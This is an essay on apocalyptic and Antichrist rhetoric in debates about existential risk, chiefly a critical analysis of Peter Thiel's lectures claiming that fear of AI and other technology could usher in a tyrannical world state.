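# Apocalyptic and end-times language in debates about existential risk

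## The religious terms and how they met the idea of existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People who debate such risks, especially those from AI, often use words from Jewish and Christian teaching about the end of the world. In the autumn of 2025, the technology investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco and called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). Thiel had named the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky alongside Thunberg. In a reply quoted in Baker's *The Church of Silicon*, Yudkowsky said that authorities from several Christian denominations do not regard Thiel's view as compatible with conventional Christian belief.

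The dispute depends on a few biblical passages. Most are short, and later readers added much of what people now associate with them.

### What the passages state and what later readers added

Eschatology is teaching about how history ends and what follows. "Apocalyptic" is narrower. It comes from the Greek word for unveiling, and scholars use "apocalypse" for a genre in which a writer recounts a revelation from a divine messenger. The genre flourished in the Near East around the beginning of the Christian era (Reilly 2001, *The Long View*). Its best-known examples are the Book of Daniel in the Hebrew Bible and the Book of Revelation in the New Testament. In the wider modern sense, people speak apocalyptically when they describe the present as the approach to a final, decisive crisis and claim that its meaning has been revealed.

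The last chapter of Daniel contains a promise that the faithful will come through a time of trouble and that the dead will rise. In verse 4, Daniel is ordered to seal the book and told that many "shall run to and fro and knowledge shall be increased". The verse does not mention machines, trade or a world state. In a commentary published posthumously in 1733, Isaac Newton took it to foretell the advance of science and faster travel. Thiel reads it similarly and adds globalization. Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, translates the Hebrew himself and thinks it more likely means that competing versions of knowledge multiply, and error with them, while only a few people understand. He admits that the wording is ambiguous, so his later remark that Daniel clearly treats the increase as bad goes further than his own translation allows.

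The phrase "peace and safety" comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Paul reminds his readers that the day of the Lord will come like a thief, and that ruin will strike just when people are saying "peace and safety" (5:3). Thiel calls this the slogan of the Antichrist. Michaelson objects that the speakers in the verse are people deceiving themselves, and that Paul goes on to praise those who do expect the end. Thiel keeps the verse's false sense of security before a disaster but adds a speaker whom Paul does not mention.

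The word "Antichrist" occurs only in the letters of John, which date from around 100 CE. The writer uses it for anyone who denies that Jesus Christ came in the flesh, and says that "even now many antichrists have come" (1 John 2:18). Word on Fire's *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley?* (2026) connects the charge with early teachers who held that Jesus had only seemed to have a body. The original accusation was therefore about doctrine and did not involve an empire.

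A ruler of sorts appears in chapter 2 of 2 Thessalonians, a letter that many scholars think Paul did not write. The writer says that before the day of the Lord, a "man of lawlessness" will sit in the temple of God and proclaim himself to be God. For now, something restrains him. The Greek word for this restrainer is *katechon*, which the writer uses first in the neuter, for a thing, and then in the masculine, for a person. He doesn't identify the restrainer because he assumes his readers already know. Once the restrainer is out of the way, the lawless one will appear and Jesus will destroy him. *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, notes that the restrainer appears nowhere else in the Bible.

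Almost everything else people say about the katechon is later interpretation. The Latin theologian Tertullian identified the man of lawlessness with the Antichrist. From the time of the emperor Constantine, Christians commonly linked the restrainer with rulers who punish wrongdoing, according to the theologian Farrow in *Corrupting the Katechon*. In the twentieth century the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazis, turned the idea of the restrainer into a theory of history. He thought some power must have filled the role in every epoch since Christ, because otherwise the world would already have ended. Thiel took the idea from Schmitt. The idea is awkward for Christians, because whatever delays the Antichrist also delays the return of Christ.

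The Book of Revelation adds a Beast whom the world worships, and Armageddon, where the kings of the earth gather for the final battle. Thiel uses "Armageddon" more loosely, for destruction by war or technology, and treats "Antichrist or Armageddon" as the same choice as "One world or none", a slogan from 1946. Farrow replies that neither Paul nor John would have thought the question sensible. In the biblical story the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his end there, so the two are not alternatives.

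Later Christians merged the Beast, the man of lawlessness, the false messiahs of whom Jesus warned and the antichrists of John's letters into a single enemy, the Antichrist. Medieval writers said that his father would be a demon and that he would reign in Jerusalem for three years and rebuild the Temple. Others have suspected living people, including Nero, the emperor Frederick II, Napoleon and Mikhail Gorbachev. Martin Luther said that the Antichrist was the institution of the papacy rather than any one pope. A modern speaker can therefore use "Antichrist" to mean a person, a type of person or a system, with some precedent for each.

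### Waiting for the perfect age, or building it

Revelation 20 describes a thousand years in which the saints reign with Christ. This period is called the Millennium, and the word "millenarian" comes from it. Millenarians, religious or not, expect the world to be transformed into a perfected age, often after a catastrophe.

Christians disagree about when the Second Coming will happen in relation to the Millennium, a perfect age of a thousand years. Premillennialists believe that disaster and persecution will come first, then Christ will return and the perfect age will begin. Postmillennialists believe that Christ will return at the end of the Millennium, and that the church will gradually rid the world of evil, with human improvement leading into the perfect age or forming part of it. Augustine instead read the thousand years as a symbol of the church's present life.

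The order of events makes a practical difference. If the world must get worse until Christ comes back, social reform can achieve nothing lasting, and the sensible thing is to convert people and wait. Abolishing slavery or banning alcohol becomes religious work if improvement is how the perfect age arrives. In *The Apocalyptic Rhetoric of Dispensational Premillennialism*, Naugle finds another reason for withdrawal in dispensationalism, an influential branch of premillennialism. Dispensationalists, who follow the nineteenth-century clergyman John Nelson Darby, divide history into periods of God's dealings with humanity and assign earthly purposes to Israel and heavenly ones to the church. Naugle thinks this leaves the church with essentially no social task. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) popularized the view and reportedly sold 18 to 20 million copies in that decade.

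American history partly fits this pattern. The religious revival of the early nineteenth century was mostly postmillennial and strengthened the campaigns against slavery and drink. When some of these campaigns stalled, part of the movement turned to William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York who calculated that Christ would return around 1843. Stephen O'Leary, a communication scholar, traces this turn in *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994). According to Berger's summary of the book in *Ends and Means*, Miller was most popular among former reformers, who had come to think that the evils of American society had deeper causes than ignorance or apathy.

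But the exceptions are large. The Millerites published, held mass meetings and sought converts on a grand scale. When Christ did not appear on October 22, 1844, the date the movement had finally settled on, some of them joined the campaign against slavery. In the 1980s, American conservatives who expected the end soon nevertheless worked hard to reform the country. Lindsey urged his readers to help keep America out of the Antichrist's hands until believers were taken up to heaven. The televangelist Pat Robertson stopped predicting doom altogether when he ran for president.

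Drawing on O'Leary's history, Berger attributes the conservative shift partly to gaining power, and with it the sense that reform might work. The Millerites had lost hope in reform before they adopted a theology of waiting, and the conservatives had gained influence before they softened theirs. This suggests that while doctrine may push people toward waiting or action, people also adjust their doctrine to what looks possible.

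### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, and refined it in 2013 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An outcome can meet the second condition without killing anyone, as a worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow might. Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers includes a repressive global regime and a misguided world government that stops technological progress.

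Many writers are less careful with these terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. The paper proposes to reserve "existential risk" primarily for extinction, because most current discussion is about extinction anyway. This would make the debate about AI clearer, but it would leave out some risks that Bostrom's definition covers. One is a "one-world totalitarian state", which Thiel has suggested that people who worry about existential risks should also consider, as if it were a separate subject. Bostrom's definition included this risk from the start, so it is odd that Thiel lists him among the Antichrist's legionnaires.

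An eschatology is a belief that history will end in a particular way, and usually that the ending will be just. Someone who warns of an existential risk claims instead that a disaster has some probability of happening. That probability may be small, people may be able to reduce it, and the disaster would have no moral purpose.

Still, the vocabularies of religious apocalypse and catastrophic risk have been closely linked since 1945. Reilly remarks that the atomic bomb made the apocalypse something everyone could believe in, one way or another. Scholars of catastrophic risk later compared the two themselves. At a conference on such risks, the social scientist Rayner argued in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe* that prophecies of doom typically combine a superhuman force, such as gods, ancestors or nature, with a demand for moral reform or a promise of a better order. He thought that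 modern warnings keep these features even when they claim a strong scientific basis. James Hughes, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, argued that secular hopes and fears about technology reproduce the old types of millennialism and their biases, such as fatalism and a tendency to over- or underestimate danger. He proposed learning to recognise these biases and separate them from sound estimates of risk, rather than dropping the subject.

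### How apocalyptic argument persuades

O'Leary's book offers the most useful tool for making such comparisons precisely. Earlier scholars had tried to explain end-times movements by a single cause, such as class conflict, disaster or mental illness. O'Leary found no cause common to all of them, but he found that people in very different movements argue in similar ways, so he asked why those arguments persuade.

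He argues that apocalyptic arguments work through claims about evil, time and authority. They start from evil. People suffer, and they want to know why God, or the order of things, allows it. The speaker replies with a claim about time, that evil will soon end and the suffering will make sense in the final accounting. Because listeners will ask how the speaker knows this, the speaker also needs an authority, which may be a prophet, a sacred text or a method of calculation.

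O'Leary also distinguishes a tragic version, in which the catastrophe is fixed, from a comic one, in which people are mistaken rather than wicked and may still correct themselves and avoid the worst. Premillennial belief leans toward the tragic version and postmillennial belief toward the comic.

Miller's case combined evil, time and authority. The evil was a society that had resisted years of campaigning, and the time was about 1843. Miller based his authority on arithmetic using the numbers in Daniel and Revelation, which anyone with a Bible could check. He and his colleagues also invited criticism and answered it in print. This openness made the prediction persuasive, but it also made its failure obvious. O'Leary rates their logic well above Lindsey's, if its premises are granted.

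In a 1997 article, O'Leary examined a secular case, Iben Browning's prediction of a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, at the beginning of December 1990. The prediction caused widespread panic in the Midwest, but no such earthquake came. Browning's date was as exact as Miller's, but its authority came from scientific calculations of tidal forces rather than from scripture. O'Leary concluded that prophecy and prediction have more in common than the sociologist Daniel Bell had allowed when he separated them, and that both draw their force from anxiety, hope, fear and excitement about the future.

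Apocalyptic language fits existential risk less closely in its treatment of evil. An earthquake threatens people without being anyone's fault, and its arrival would not justify past suffering or set anything right. A forecast can therefore share a prophecy's urgency and appeal to special knowledge without its moral story, so calling a warning "apocalyptic" does not show which of these elements it has.

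Berger makes a different complaint, that O'Leary explains how the argument resolves questions about evil and time but not why people long for the end, sometimes with evident joy. Miller's own description of Christ appearing in the clouds is ecstatic. Berger also thinks O'Leary gives too little weight to the economic and political troubles that made Miller's audience receptive. Both points seem fair. The theory shows how the parts of an apocalyptic argument fit together, but we also need history to explain why a particular audience accepted it.

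### Believing, borrowing and resembling

Much of the confusion in these debates comes from running together belief in a prophecy, use of its imagery, and mere similarity of form.

Miller believed. He thought that scripture foretold real events and that he had worked out roughly when they would happen.

Friedrich Engels was an atheist, but he praised Thomas Müntzer, an apocalyptic preacher of the Reformation, and interpreted Müntzer's kingdom of God as a communist ideal. Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, uses this example to show that religious ideas about the end can influence secular thinkers. The connection is well established because Engels drew it himself.

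Browning's forecast only resembled a prophecy. Its form was similar, and that alone is no evidence that he took anything from religion.

Scholars sometimes mistake a resemblance to apocalyptic texts for a borrowing from them. When George W. Bush announced the strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, he said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars heard an echo of Revelation 6, where the mighty hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones thinks it far more likely that Bush meant literal caves, since the Taliban hid in them. He proposes that scholars claim an apocalyptic influence only where a writer explicitly mentions apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. He accepts that this rule will miss some real influences. In those cases, he says, scholars may describe the similarity but cannot know where it came from.

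By that rule, most warnings about AI or climate change would need explicit religious references before anyone could call them borrowings, let alone beliefs. Thiel's lectures clearly contain such references, but it is harder to say whether he believes the religious ideas or only borrows them. He defines the Antichrist as an evil king, tyrant or anti-messiah "who appears in the end times", and he treats Daniel as a guide to the direction of history. But he warns against identifying the katechon too closely with any one thing, and he is unsure whether the course Daniel describes is inevitable. Farrow complains that Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe show no interest in Jesus Christ, and thinks they have adopted the symbols without the faith.

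## Peter Thiel's argument that the Antichrist would come promising safety

Thiel thinks a future tyrant would win power by frightening people with the end of the world and then offering to prevent it. He bases this political argument on prophecy, but readers can judge most of it without sharing his faith. He has made it in published interviews and essays, and in private lectures that other people recorded and leaked. The published versions are noticeably more careful.

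### From the Hoover interviews to Nashville

Thiel's fullest public account is a two-part interview that the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, recorded on October 8, 2024. The interviewer, Peter Robinson, says Thiel was thinking about a book and trying out his ideas on small groups. By September 2025 Thiel had also lectured off the record at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin, according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* In 2025 he also discussed the subject with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who raised what may be the hardest objection.

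ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit whose name stands for "Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society", organised the San Francisco lectures at the Commonwealth Club on four evenings, the last of them October 6, 2025. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) reported beforehand that the organisers would not allow recordings or transcripts to be published. Recordings got out anyway, and the Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private 'Antichrist lectures'* (2025) described them on October 10. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'* reports that its writer, a critic of Thiel, obtained transcripts and checked them against the audio, and that Reuters and the Guardian had transcripts too. Because several newsrooms had the same material, the direct quotations are fairly reliable.

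The religious magazine First Things published an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe, "Voyages to the End of the World", in its November 2025 issue. Thiel spoke in Paris in January 2026 and in Rome in March. The Catholic universities first linked to the Rome lectures denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that Thiel called Pope Leo XIV an unwitting "Chinese communist agent" for supporting AI regulation at the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30. Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", in July.

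The most recent series was four lectures at a Masonic temple in Nashville, from September 28 to October 19, 2026. Politico obtained recordings of the September 28 and October 5 lectures. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in them Thiel said Barack Obama and the pope were using the unpopularity of AI to boost their own popularity. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Someone also recorded the last lecture, and *The Global Capital of Protestantism*, published by the pro-pope newsletter Letters from Leo, quotes Thiel urging the city to "get over your inferiority complex and fight".

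Pirate Wires, a site founded by the chief marketing officer of Thiel's venture capital firm Founders Fund, had permission to publish a friendlier account of all four nights in Nashville, which Talking Points Memo's *A Gothic Telling of Peter Thiel’s Rivalry With the Antichrist* summarises. In the latest report, from November 8, Uniting Now (2026) claimed in *PETER THIEL WARNS THAT A FUTURE DEMOCRATIC PRESIDENT WHO WANTS TO REGULATE* that Thiel equated a hypothetical Democratic president with the Antichrist in leaked Nashville remarks. The newsletter paraphrases the remark at second hand, so it is weak evidence of what Thiel said.

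### Two novels and a plot hole

Thiel takes his picture of the Antichrist largely from two works of fiction. One is *A Short Tale of the Antichrist*, published in 1900 by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Its villain is a gifted humanitarian who believes in God but, deep down, prefers himself. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things, Thiel and Wolfe dwell on the villain's bestselling book, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, which pleases traditionalists and radicals, individualists and socialists. The villain tells the world that Christ brought a sword and that he himself will bring peace.

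As emperor of the world, he does end war and hunger. At a council in Jerusalem, he offers each of the Christian churches what it most treasures, and nearly everyone accepts. A small group instead asks him to confess Christ, and he refuses. Later the Jews, who had taken him for their messiah, rise against him. As he marches on them, the earth opens near the Dead Sea and swallows him and his army, and Christ returns to reign for a thousand years.

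The English priest Robert Hugh Benson told a similar story in *Lord of the World* (1907). Julian Felsenburgh, a senator from Vermont, becomes President of Europe and then of the world. According to Patheos' *Popes, Prophecies, and the Apocalypse*, secular socialism looks so successful under him that most of the remaining Catholics defect. Persecution, including the massacre of Rome, then reduces the Church to a few million people in hiding. The last pope, Felsenburgh's physical double, waits for the end in Nazareth with twelve cardinals, one of whom is a traitor.

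Thiel admires both books but thinks they share a "plot hole", because neither explains how one man could persuade the whole world to submit. He told the Hoover Institution that the Antichrist in these stories just gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember afterwards. Thiel argues that Solovyov and Benson lacked an explanation because they wrote before anyone could imagine weapons that might end civilization, as everybody could after 1945. In his version, "the Antichrist takes over by talking about Armageddon", and people hand him power because the alternative is the destruction of everything.

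Thiel gives Benson slightly too little credit. In Benson's novel, Felsenburgh first becomes a hero by making peace with an Eastern empire just when Europe expects a ruinous war, so fear already helps him rise to power. If anything, this supports Thiel's idea, since a novelist writing forty years before the atomic bomb also found it plausible that a frightened public would reward a peacemaker with too much power.

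Thiel also draws on John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal, who held that believers have a duty to watch for the Antichrist and imagined him as a final dictator. René Girard, a French theorist whom Thiel knew, wrote that the Antichrist would boast of delivering the peace and tolerance that Christianity had promised but failed to bring. Girard also thought that people copy one another's desires, and Thiel uses this idea when he calls a world state the biggest crowd, and so the biggest danger of collective madness. According to Farrow, the theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to the work of Carl Schmitt, Thiel's source for the katechon.

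*Voyages to the End of the World*, Thiel and Wolfe's essay in First Things, also draws on Schmitt, who doubted that humanity could ever unite politically, because it has no enemy on this planet. Thiel and Wolfe apply this idea to *Watchmen*, Alan Moore's comic of 1986–87. Adrian Veidt, a billionaire industrialist, fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the Americans and Soviets set up a world government to protect the planet. The essay calls Veidt "a type of Antichrist", who knows that one secures power by scaring people about the future.

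### The argument step by step

Thiel has never set the case out formally. Put together from the Hoover interview, where he states it most fully, it goes like this:

1. Technology has given human beings the means to destroy the world.
2. People who fear this enough will accept a world state that promises to prevent it.
3. A world state would hold total power, with no rival to check it and nowhere for anyone to escape to.
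4. People neglect this danger, because they see a world state as the cure for the other dangers.
5. A world state therefore deserves more worry than Armageddon does.

Thiel supports the third step with Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely and with a guess about taxes. Today someone who dislikes a state's taxes can move, which restrains the state, and Thiel suspects that rates would climb very high if nobody could leave. He compares the result to East Germany with no way out. He also argues that preventing anyone on Earth from building dangerous AI would require monitoring every keystroke everywhere, a conclusion he draws from Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers extremely effective global policing as a response to dangerous technologies.

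Thiel says biblical language has a practical use. The film slogan "One world or none" offers one acceptable option and one unthinkable one, so the listener chooses world government. "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes both options sound terrible, which pushes people to look for a third. He insists that he isn't a Calvinist and that people can still shape what happens. Much of the usual complaint that apocalyptic talk makes people fatalistic therefore doesn't apply to his argument, though his listeners may still hear it as fatalistic.

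### The strongest version

The argument is stronger without the Antichrist. If a dangerous technology built anywhere could kill everyone, an authority that wants to prevent this has a reason to extend its power everywhere. And since people can't unlearn how to build the technology, the emergency never ends, so the authority never has an obvious moment to give its powers back.

People living under an ordinary tyranny can flee abroad, compare their lives with those of people in neighbouring countries, and sometimes get help from a foreign power. Under one world government they would have no other country to turn to or compare with their own, so a mistake made while setting it up could be permanent. Permanence is also why people who study existential risk care so much about extinction. If a modest chance of losing the future for good justifies serious effort to prevent extinction, it should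 also justify serious effort to prevent a permanent tyranny. Anyone who proposes a global safety regime ought to count lasting totalitarianism among its risks.

Thiel grants that new technologies may be dangerous but thinks it even more dangerous not to develop them. In a society without growth, he argues, one group can gain only what another loses, so politics becomes nastier and the country drifts toward autocracy even if nobody planned it. On this view, halting technology would itself raise the risk of tyranny that the halt was supposed to justify.

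This deserves more attention than it usually gets from people who find the rest of the lectures absurd. But the claim about stagnation is shakier than the one about permanence. Thiel often cites Norman Angell's 1910 bestseller, which argued that trade had made a great war pointless, as a warning against complacency about globalization. But European countries also went to war in 1914 while their economies were growing, so growth doesn't guarantee peace, though it may make conflict less likely. Thiel's argument also concerns a society with zero growth, so it has little bearing on rules that slow one technology while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

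### Does fear lead to a world state?

Thiel, like almost everyone in these debates, accepts that technology could cause a vast catastrophe. In the other half of the Hoover Institution interview, he asks why nobody relates nuclear weapons that could rain down fire and brimstone to the biblical texts that describe something similar. Some accounts of the lectures obscure this. Talking Points Memo summarises Thiel in Nashville as holding that fears of climate change, nuclear war and AI are manifestations of the Antichrist, meant to make people afraid of their own technology. The published version, in which the danger is real and the tyrant exploits it, is better, because if the fears were only a trick, the argument would lose its first step and leave no hard choice to discuss.

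The second step is harder to support, though Thiel and Wolfe do have evidence that fear made world government popular. Wendell Willkie's *One World*, which called for world government, was a huge bestseller in 1943. After the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. In 1963, months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy spoke of an international system capable of resolving disputes.

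None of this produced a world state. People have feared nuclear war for eighty years, at times intensely, but in that time they have mostly built rival arsenals and alliances. Thiel and Wolfe admit that the Cold War "threw a curtain" over the project.

Thiel's own sources give reason to doubt his second step. At the start of *Watchmen*, the whole world already fears nuclear war, but the fear has not united anyone, so Veidt has to invent an enemy from another planet. Nuclear weapons and AI are dangers that countries pose to one another, so fear of them tends to make each country want to be stronger than the rest. Schmitt's remark about humanity lacking an enemy supports the same doubt. Thiel can still say that a world state would only need to come about once, perhaps after a disaster much worse than any so far. That is possible, but it is a claim about an unlikely event with terrible consequences,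 the same sort of claim that his opponents make about AI.

### How total, and for how long?

A world government would include everyone, but it would not necessarily control everything. Robinson asks Thiel about the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule's view that large government can be good if it rests on Christian ethics and respects subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest capable unit should solve each problem. Thiel replies that subsidiarity is fine in theory, but that once people treat climate change or nuclear weapons as absolute priorities, no city council will get to decide about them because the power will move to the top.

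That is a reasonable worry about how institutions grow, but an international authority can fall far short of a world state. An agency that inspected a few kinds of facility, and had no army or power to tax, would leave national governments in place as rivals and refuges. Thiel's third step is about monopoly, so it gets weaker as the proposed body gets smaller.

Thiel accepts something like this himself when he talks about trade. He does not want to end globalization, but he thinks countries should have their trade treaties negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade, because they will fight over every clause. The same approach would suit a treaty on AI, with sceptics arguing over the details. In the Hoover interview, Thiel does not explain why a treaty negotiated this way would be acceptable for steel but sinister for AI.

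Thiel also seems unsure that a world state would last. He points out that in the biblical order of events, the Antichrist comes first, his government doesn't quite work, and Armageddon happens anyway. He also imagines a fine communist world government whose AI still goes mad. *Voyages* ends with the manga *One Piece*, in which a secretive ruler's World Government has suppressed old technology for eight hundred years, and Thiel and Wolfe say that this regime cannot last either. If they are right, this weakens the strongest reason for fearing a world state, which is that nobody could ever undo it. A different objection is that a world state might fail to provide the safety for which people gave up their freedom. This objection seems to me more useful, because defenders of any scheme would have to answer it by showing that the scheme would work.

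### Does neglect show that a danger is large?

Thiel treats the taboo on discussing the Antichrist as evidence that people neglect the danger. He observes that anyone can say in public that the world is sleepwalking into Armageddon, but a person who mentions the Antichrist gets asked what planet he comes from. Thiel concludes that since nobody worries about the Antichrist, we should be "way more worried" about him.

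The taboo may only concern the word "Antichrist". Secular people avoid it because it is religious, but they discuss dictatorship, surveillance and censorship all the time. Bostrom's 2002 list shows that the field Thiel criticises has not ignored the subject either. Religious people don't avoid the word. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* describes an analysis of the lectures by David Gibson of Fordham University, who points out that the end times have been a theme in American Christianity from the Great Awakenings to the *Left Behind* novels. Farrow calls Thiel's claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist untrue, and adds that *Voyages* was the magazine's second most popular article of 2025.

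Even real neglect would not be evidence that a danger is large. Almost nobody worries about the next reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, but that has no bearing on how bad it would be. Neglect can indicate where a little extra effort would help most. If two dangers are equally serious and thousands of people work on one of them, the next person should probably work on the other. Thiel could draw that conclusion about a world state if he first showed, on other grounds, that one is likely enough and bad enough to compare with nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, but he mostly skips this step.

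Thiel has a stronger, related point. People looking for a solution tend to underrate its drawbacks, and someone who regards global governance as the answer to AI risk has a motive not to think hard about how it could go wrong. This is a good reason to examine such proposals closely, but it doesn't show whether they are sound.

### From a world state to national rules on AI

Most existing and proposed AI law is national or regional. A country that requires its largest developers to test their models still has courts, elections and neighbours, and a company that dislikes the rules can move. Such a country lacks the features that make a world state frightening, so Thiel needs a further claim to turn his argument into an objection to ordinary regulation.

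Thiel could say that national rules tend to spread and merge into global control. According to Tuddenham, he presents efforts to rein in AI as a path to centralized control. But a slippery-slope argument needs evidence that each step makes the next more likely, and national rules could easily make global control less likely. Countries that manage a danger tolerably well by themselves have less reason to hand it to a world authority. A serious accident in a country with no rules might increase support for world government far more than any domestic testing law would.

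Thiel could also argue that national rules are useless because somebody abroad will build the dangerous system anyway, so anyone serious about safety will end up wanting global enforcement. This argument has some force against a complete ban, but much less against rules that reduce accidents at home or make companies report them, which are worth having even if other countries do nothing. The keystroke example also assumes that the aim is to stop everyone from programming AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which its models gain new capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Whether or not that is a good idea, it would not require monitoring everyone's keyboard.

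### Could any safety measure look innocent?

In the Hoover interview, Thiel says the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, a redistributor, a philanthropist and an effective altruist, and would seem more Christian than Christ. The Antichrist would promise peace and safety, and Thiel concedes there is nothing wrong with either.

Thiel's argument makes the Antichrist hard to tell apart from a decent person. If we should expect the deceiver to show kindness and concern for safety, then a sincere proposal and a wicked one look the same, and the more appealing a proposal is, the more suspicious a nervous listener will find it. Safety advocates could not clear their names by behaving well, and because the accusation would fit them whatever they did, it gives us no information about them.

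Thiel does suggest an answer to this problem, though he makes little of it. He says that humanitarian ideals go wrong when they get "overly combined with state power", and uses the parable of the Good Samaritan as an example. Helping a stranger is good, but forcing everyone to help, in a world without borders, is in his view close to the opposite. This suggests judging a measure by whether people can refuse it or leave, whether someone has the power to repeal it, and whether a rival remains who could expose its failures, rather than by how nice its supporters sound. A safety rule could pass this test even where a measure that promoted technology failed it.

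In Solovyov's tale, the emperor's good works are real, and the faithful expose him by asking him to confess Christ. That test makes sense within Christianity, but it doesn't help anyone decide which secular institutions to fear.

### The "legionnaires" and the claim that regulation is evil

Thiel's "legionnaires" remark about Thunberg, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others comes from the leaked San Francisco lectures. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) connects the label with arguing for world government, which would be a narrower charge than disliking technology. That charge fits Bostrom, who has at least written about global governance, better than Thunberg, who campaigns about the climate. Elsewhere in the recordings, Thiel is more tentative about Thunberg, calling her "maybe sort of a type or a shadow".

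The remark does not call any of these people the Antichrist, since a legionnaire serves in somebody else's army, possibly without knowing whose. The remark is still far from the Hoover criterion, because none of them holds state power and other people remain free to ignore their policy arguments.

Yudkowsky's reply, that Thiel's theology is unconventional, addresses the "Antichrist" label but not the political argument. For a Christian listener, the label may matter most, because it turns a disagreement about policy into a question of whose side God is on. For anyone else, a better reply would address whether the controls Yudkowsky wants could be kept limited.

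Reporters often say that Thiel considers regulation itself evil. According to a Washington Post podcast description (2025), he asserts that people who favour regulation are "against God". Those words are the newspaper's summary, not a quotation from the recordings. Neither of his First Things essays discusses AI regulation. *Voyages* briefly mentions AI among the fears that have multiplied since the 1980s, and *The Pope and the Antichrist* lists it among the dangers that worry the young.

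Paraphrases have distorted the second essay the most. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times, and that he suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who promoted a shared global ethic, of being the Antichrist. Fortune (2026) nevertheless describes the essay's Antichrist as a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes". RELEVANT writes that Thiel suggests the late Pope Francis might be the Antichrist. The essay does ask whether Benedict suspected Francis, but concludes that he suspected someone else.

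The published record supports only the claim that Thiel thinks fear of technology could lead people to accept a world state, and that such a state would be the work, or the likeness, of the Antichrist. In the leaked lectures, he goes further and connects the idea to living opponents. The claim that every regulation is evil comes from paraphrases by journalists and critics.

### What Thiel owns and why it matters

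Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook, and invests in AI. According to Talking Points Memo, Palantir has contracts with cities, states and the federal government that support surveillance by police and immigration officers. Fortune concludes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. His guess about taxes also matches his spending. In January 2026 he gave $3 million to groups fighting a proposed tax on California's billionaires, according to International Business Times' *Peter Thiel Warns of Coming Antichrist in Rome Lectures*.

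In the third quarter of 2025, however, when the San Francisco lectures began, Thiel's fund Thiel Macro sold its stakes in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and in Tesla, and bought more Apple and Microsoft, so he was not clearly betting on AI hardware at the time. Financial interests also don't determine what people say about AI. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him, though all three run companies that a slowdown would affect.

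Thiel's wealth and any profit he makes from the argument don't affect whether its conclusion follows from its premises, or whether a world state would be inescapable.

Much of Thiel's case depends on trusting his judgement about how likely a world government is, which warnings are sincere, and how much harm safety rules have already done. Nobody can deduce these from premises. When a speaker stands to lose money from regulation, listeners should want outside evidence for such judgements and notice which dangers he leaves out.

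### Palantir and the ruler who needs it

Douthat raised one such danger in the New York Times interview, which The WinePress excerpts in *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican*. He pointed out that Thiel invests heavily in military and surveillance technology, and argued that an Antichrist who came to power through fear of technological change would want such tools. That Antichrist might well stop all further progress and keep what Palantir had already built. Douthat asked whether Thiel could end up hastening the arrival of the figure he warns about.

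Thiel answered, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Douthat said he didn't think so either, but wanted to know how a world might come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel then returned to the subject of stagnation and said the entire world had submitted to "peace and safetyism" for fifty years.

Thiel's reply doesn't answer the objection, because Douthat asked about consequences and Thiel talked about his intentions and then about a different cause. By Thiel's own account, a world state would need to be able to watch everyone, so surveillance technology would help bring about his third step. It is odd that he worries so much about regulators, who on his theory supply the motive for such a state, and so little about the companies that supply the means. His favourite modern example of the Antichrist, Veidt, is an industrialist with a private supply of advanced technology.

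Thiel could have given a better answer by saying that a tool is less dangerous when several competing governments have it than when only one does, and that free countries need good intelligence to resist a would-be world ruler. This would fit his theory of the katechon, but it would also raise the theory's most awkward feature.

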